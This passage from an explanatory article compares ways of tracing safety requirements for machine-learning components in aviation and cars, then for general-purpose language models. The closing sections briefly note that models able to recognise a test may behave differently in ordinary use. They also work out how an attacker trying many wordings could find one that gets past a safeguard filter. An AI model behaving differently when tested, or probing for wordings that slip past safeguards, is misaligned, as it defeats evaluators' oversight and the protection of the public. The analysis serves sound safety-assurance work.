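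The proposal is not yet law. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and further techniques, including reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its own actions, often without a fixed set of labelled examples. A table of images would not describe that training, so engineers would need to trace the simulated situations and the reward instead. Aravantinos and Diehl had excluded reinforcement learning from their proposal.

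The industry standard ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, would supply the detailed process. Pai (2023), in a mailing-list post titled *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, wrote that the committee hoped regulators would endorse the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, a recognised way of meeting their rules. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), reviewers could comment on the draft until mid-September 2025.

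ED-324 appears to be unpublished as of early December 2026, and EUROCAE still listed it as a draft in late October. The committee's supporting information, use cases and analysis of reinforcement learning are not due until June 2027, so early users may have the standard without worked examples.

### Cars and industrial systems

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262 with a safety process for AI that includes requirements for data sets. For the systems that IEC 61508 covers, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to use AI in safety functions and which existing methods apply, but it is a technical report and does not set requirements.

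Markus Borg, Englund and Durán had asked where the links from a pedestrian braking function should end. Borg later worked with other colleagues on SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator, and they published a complete safety case for its learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is safe enough for a stated use. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that covers the steps from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment.

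SMIRK combines two of the end points that Borg named. The team linked requirements to the training and test data, and added a safety cage to reject images unlike those the network was trained on. They deliberately kept the operating conditions minimal. SMIRK is good evidence that a team can complete the chain for a small problem, but a coverage model for real city traffic would be far larger.

### Whether coverage gives any confidence

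Aravantinos and Diehl published their paper together with the reviews from SAFECOMP, a safety conference that rejected it in 2019. One reviewer praised the version links but wrote that the domain coverage model "does not give any confidence" that a trained network will meet its high-level requirements.

The reviewer has a point. An engineer could read LLR-31 and predict what the code should do, but nobody can predict from 1,000 images of pedestrians at dusk whether the network will detect the next one, because the network might have learned from the pavement behind them.

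The best reply is that coverage is necessary for confidence, but the confidence has to come from testing. EASA calls an assessment of the data's completeness and representativeness a "prerequisite" for ensuring performance on unseen data. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the chance that it finds all of 3,000 independent test pedestrians is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if it finds all 3,000, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

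This calculation holds only for conditions like those in the test set. If the test images also lack mostly hidden people at dusk, a perfect score is no evidence of how well the detector finds them. The coverage model shows where the result applies and can show how much more testing a stronger result would need. To reach the same confidence in each of the 60 cells separately, the developers would need 180,000 test images, three times as many as they used for training, and the detector would have to find every person in them.

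Engineers might hope to avoid this cost by deriving a guarantee from the training data. EASA asks developers for generalisation bounds, which limit how far the error in service can differ from the error in training. One classical bound on that gap is

√[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*],

where *N* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d* measures how complex a pattern the type of network can fit. If *d* and *N* are both one million and δ is 5 per cent, the bound is about 0.83, so a network with no errors in training might still be wrong 83 per cent of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take more than 120 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests bounds from a large test set in the meantime.

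A full table with good test results in each cell still leaves out whatever the engineers did not think to list. EASA concedes that simple parameters such as time of day may be "too shallow" for images, and that nobody can codify every possible background. The reviewer's objection therefore holds against coverage alone, but it is weaker against coverage combined with testing, which still depends on how well the test images represent the road.

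### What the links do secure

Links to data and training make a network reproducible, which is valuable even if they do not guarantee its behaviour. An assessor can use the recorded data, architecture and configuration to repeat the training and check that it gives the same weights, or at least the same performance. Without these records, nobody could be sure that the network in the car came from the data in the safety argument.

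Trace links also help engineers find causes. If the car hits somebody standing between parked cars at dusk, the engineers can check whether the relevant cell is empty. If they suspect a badly calibrated camera, they can use the links to the source data to find every image from that camera. The links cannot prove that missing or faulty images caused the detection failure, but they narrow the search, and the engineers can test the explanation by correcting the data and retraining.

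The benefit after a change is more limited. Suppose the developers extend HLR-8 from 40 to 50 metres. If they add one distance band for the extra 10 metres, the table gains 12 empty cells, and the developers know which images to collect. In the hand-written controller, the links also identified the few tests that a new threshold affected. But retraining the detector can change any of its weights, so the new images might improve detection at 45 metres and make it worse at 10. The developers also have to repeat the tests in all the old cells.

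## The view that requirements should be traced to the behaviour of the finished model

After retraining the pedestrian detector, the developers may have a perfect record of how they produced the new weights, but they must test the new network to find out whether it misses more people than the old one. Some engineers and regulators therefore want to link requirements to evidence about the finished model, however it was built. This works well for small networks when engineers already know the right answers. For the detector, it can support a claim of a modest failure rate, but it does little to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test.

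### The FAA's concern about process standards

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) accepts that learning breaks the links between a component's requirements and its design, and splits the remaining work in two. Engineers treat the trained model as a mathematical function and gather evidence about what that function does. They treat the code that runs the model as ordinary software and trace it to the model's definition by the usual methods.

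The draft standard ED-324 focuses on how developers should manage data and training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that it emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. A team could follow every step of a process and still produce a poor detector. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025), Pham, an FAA specialist, gives a principle that supports this concern: checks against a component's requirements should not depend on how it is built, because engineers allocate those requirements without regard to how developers will build it.

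Manufacturers have taken a similar position. The US trade association AIA wants regulators to judge AI by its role in the overall system "rather than by regulating the model itself", and to hold equally risky functions to the same requirements whether or not they use AI.

The FAA and the process standards differ less than it seems, and mainly over which evidence should count most. SAE International and EUROCAE also describe their draft as performance-based, EASA's objectives include tests of the trained model, and the FAA asks about training data.

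### Six characteristics as requirements

The FAA has described six characteristics that show whether a trained model can reliably do its job. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them. The table pairs the FAA's definitions, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them, with invented requirements for the pedestrian detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement for the detector |
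|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the modelling data | Reported distances are within 0.5 metres of the marked distances in 95 per cent of images |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Inside, report every pedestrian within 40 metres; outside, for instance in heavy snow, signal that the output is invalid |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Miss fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 |
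| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Show the miss rate with 95 per cent confidence |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | A 5 per cent change in brightness moves the reported distance by less than 0.5 metres |
| Data completeness | Modelling data cover the valid inputs | Every cell of the coverage table contains images |

An engineer can trace each of these requirements up to HLR-8 and down to a measurement without going through any individual weight.

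The FAA's definition of behaviour is a little awkward because it classes output inside the operational design domain as intended and output outside it as unintended. If a detector ignores people in dark coats inside the domain, the FAA's scheme would treat this as error rather than unintended behaviour, although no requirement asked for it. The label matters little if the tests include plenty of dark coats, but otherwise the measured error will look fine despite the failure.

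Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, propose similar requirements for a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. They want limits on missed aircraft and false alarms overall and in particular situations, such as when the other aircraft is very close, because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. They would prefer an independent party to collect the final test data, but at a minimum, the data should come from separate flights.

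### The Recommended Cruise Level function

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function is an example of the FAA's approach. A conventional algorithm could already find the best cruising altitude, but it needed a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small network. Kyle Ford of Collins says in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report of a conference panel, that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the company wanted to test the certification path. Collins worked with the FAA for over a year.

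The FAA used an issue paper, a document in which it agrees with an applicant on how to certify something that existing guidance does not cover. Collins described the network's design and operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The evidence therefore included a good deal about training as well as the finished model's behaviour. The FAA approved the issue paper, which sets out a means of compliance under several of its equipment standards. The published accounts also rely on Collins employees, who have an interest in presenting the project as a model for others.

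The function avoids much of the traceability problem because the old algorithm gives the right answer for any input. If the function had four inputs and engineers tried 100 values of each, there would be 100 million combinations. Even if the algorithm took a second per answer, 1,000 computers could work through them all in about 28 hours. Engineers could then check the network against every answer without labelling any examples by hand.

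This comparison also partly serves the purpose of backward links. If the network recommends an altitude that differs from the algorithm's by more than an agreed tolerance, no requirement calls for that behaviour, and the engineers can list every such case on the grid. They cannot do this for the pedestrian detector, because there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels, and no algorithm can determine which real street images contain a person.

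### Proving properties of a network

A network might behave badly in the gaps between a grid's points. For some networks, engineers can cover the gaps with a mathematical proof. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 prototype networks for it, each with 300 units like those in the earlier code for one layer. The networks take in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advise whether to turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder was sufficiently close and on a collision course.

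To prove such a property, engineers use a solver to search for an input that violates it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Suppose a small network has one input *x*, between −1 and 2, and two units that calculate max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The network outputs their sum, which is required to be at most 2. When *x* is positive, only the first unit is active, so the output is *x*, which is at most 2. When *x* is negative, only the second is active, so the output is −*x*, which is at most 1. When *x* is zero, the output is zero, so these three cases prove that the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

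Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most of these cases. It starts with a trial assignment of values that may break some of the units' rules, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when the repairs fail. The problem is NP-complete, so some networks will probably remain very slow to check.

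A successful proof is the strongest forward link available for a learned component. It ties a requirement to the weights as a whole, and nobody has to understand what any single weight does.

The ACAS Xu networks are still a benchmark for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 186 combinations of network and property, each with a 116-second time limit. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

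However, size is a poor guide to what the tools can handle. Some of the classifier's properties concern changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. For vision transformers, a more complicated type of network, the proposers cut the models down to fewer than 80,000 parameters to make them easier to verify. The benchmark closest to the pedestrian detector is a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, with a much smaller network in place of its main part and images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

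A greater obstacle is that the properties these tools try to prove are much narrower than the requirements. In the YOLO benchmark, a tool tries to prove that the network will still find an object after small changes to one image. HLR-8 covers every image with a pedestrian within 40 metres, and nobody can describe that set as a formula over pixels. Gariel and colleagues make the same point about good performance in all weather. A developer could prove that the detector is stable under small changes to each of its 60,000 training images and still know little about how it will perform on a street that isn't in them.

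An assessor would also have to check that a proof applies to the network on the aircraft, because many tools prove results for exact arithmetic, and computers round numbers. In 2026 the competition's organisers stopped allowing any tolerance when deciding whether a counterexample disproved another tool's result, and put counterexamples that failed by up to 0.0001 in a separate class. They also deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one, because a false proof could do more harm than no proof.

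### How many tests a failure rate needs

For a requirement like HLR-8, the main evidence has to come from testing. The earlier calculation for 3,000 pedestrians is one case of a general rule. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* at 95 per cent confidence, engineers need this chance to be 5 per cent or less, so

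*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. A higher confidence level has a similar effect. *DEM* (2024) describes a method that aims for 99 per cent confidence, which would take 4.6/*p* trials with no failures.

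The usual aviation target is at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for 342 years without a failure. The impracticality of such testing is the best argument for process standards, and a serious difficulty for the FAA's position at higher levels of criticality. Tests can provide enough evidence for a system that advises pilots on altitude much more easily than for one whose failure would destroy the aircraft. Simulators can run far more trials, but the result depends on how closely the simulator resembles the world.

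The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, and they might all show the same person. Separate journeys, like the separate flights that Gariel and colleagues want, give much better evidence.

Finally, the tests have to resemble use. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 20 people in dark coats at night and nobody else. If they make up 1 per cent of the test pedestrians, the overall miss rate is 1 in 2,000, and the detector has a 22 per cent chance of finding all 3,000 test pedestrians. On winter evenings they might make up 20 per cent of the people on the road, which would raise the miss rate to 1 in 100. The calculation, though correct for the test set, would understate the winter miss rate by a factor of ten or more.

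### Why tests do not supply the backward links

An engineer who writes a test from a requirement starts with something the model should do. Suppose the detector also reports a pedestrian whenever a certain bus-stop poster is in view. The tests of HLR-8 all contain real pedestrians, so the detector passes them. The developers could add a requirement against false reports and test it on empty streets, but they would find the fault only if one of the streets had the poster. In hand-written code, structural coverage could reveal a branch for the poster even if nobody had thought of posters, but behavioural tests have no equivalent way to reveal unexpected behaviour.

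Proofs are limited in the same way. The ACAS Xu benchmark has ten properties, and a network could satisfy all of them while giving any advice on inputs they don't cover.

According to the FAA's roadmap, the agency and NASA are exploring the Overarching Properties, a framework in which developers argue that a system has three general properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the stated behaviour is what people need, correctness means that the system behaves as stated, and innocuity means that any part of the system not needed for the stated behaviour has no unacceptable effect. Forward links mainly support correctness, and backward links mainly support innocuity.

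The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI and wants more research into the aberrant behaviour of learned systems. It suggests stress-testing the component extensively and also testing the whole system and aircraft to examine the effects of failures. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* applies the Overarching Properties to a Level A function and gives examples of requirements that address the risks of a component that may behave unpredictably.

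Engineers can also search for faults deliberately. Gariel and colleagues mention tools that generate synthetic images to provoke unexpected behaviour. If a search found the poster, the developers could write a requirement about it, retrain the network and add a test, much as a conventional team deals with an orphan. But they cannot check every possible image the way a conventional team can check every line of its code, so a search that finds no faults is weak evidence that none exist.

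### A chain for a general-purpose model

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have no single function from which to start a chain, so their developers often start from a hazard instead. One example comes from the system card, a report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and from the company's safety framework at the time, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

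The hazard was that somebody with little expertise would use Opus 4 to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to produce or obtain such weapons and use them. In one evaluation, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as a control group. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's capability threshold, so it applied the protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

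| Link | State of the link |
|---|---|
| Hazard to threshold | Present, but "significantly" depends on expert judgement |
| Threshold to evaluation | Present but indirect, because a good plan is not a weapon |
| Evaluation to safeguard | Present, because the policy required the protections |
| Safeguard back to hazard | Partial: testers can find ways round the filters but cannot count the ones they missed |
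| Capability to training data and weights | Missing |
| Model back to hazards | Missing: nobody has a full list of the model's capabilities to check against the thresholds |

Unlike a test of HLR-8, the evaluation checks for something that the developers hope is absent, so in that respect it resembles a backward check. But it can find only the dangerous capabilities that somebody has already named. A capability with no threshold would go undetected, as the low-speed branch would in a project that never measures coverage.

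A developer could join these links in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes several arguments the developer might use, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy despite being able to cause one. Capability evaluations mostly support the first argument. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer has to rely on the safeguards or the model's tendencies, which are both harder to measure. Models that can recognise a test weaken this evidence further, because they may behave differently in ordinary use.

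### Behaviour specifications as requirements

A published behaviour specification is the closest thing a general-purpose model has to high-level requirements. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe, mostly in ordinary language, how the companies want their models to behave and what should take priority when instructions conflict. Evaluators can write test conversations for a clause and link the scores to it. However, a clause about honesty has no pass mark, and two careful people might disagree about whether an answer meets it.

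A bigger problem is that a chatbot has no operational design domain. The detector's developers could at least divide its operating conditions into 60 cells. A chatbot's users may ask about tax law, paste in computer code or describe a medical emergency, so nobody can say what a representative set of tests would contain, and a failure rate measured on one set may not hold for another.

Some users also choose their inputs to make the model fail. Suppose a safeguard fails for 1 in 10,000 wordings of a dangerous request. By the rule of 3/*p*, an attacker whose program tries 30,000 wordings at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. A safeguard that rarely fails for ordinary users may therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker.

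A company that uses a general-purpose model for a single job can restore some of the missing structure. If it uses the model to sort aircraft maintenance reports, for instance, it can state which kinds of report the model will receive, write requirements for the sorting, and test the model on its own past reports. The results would apply only to that job and the version of the model it tested.
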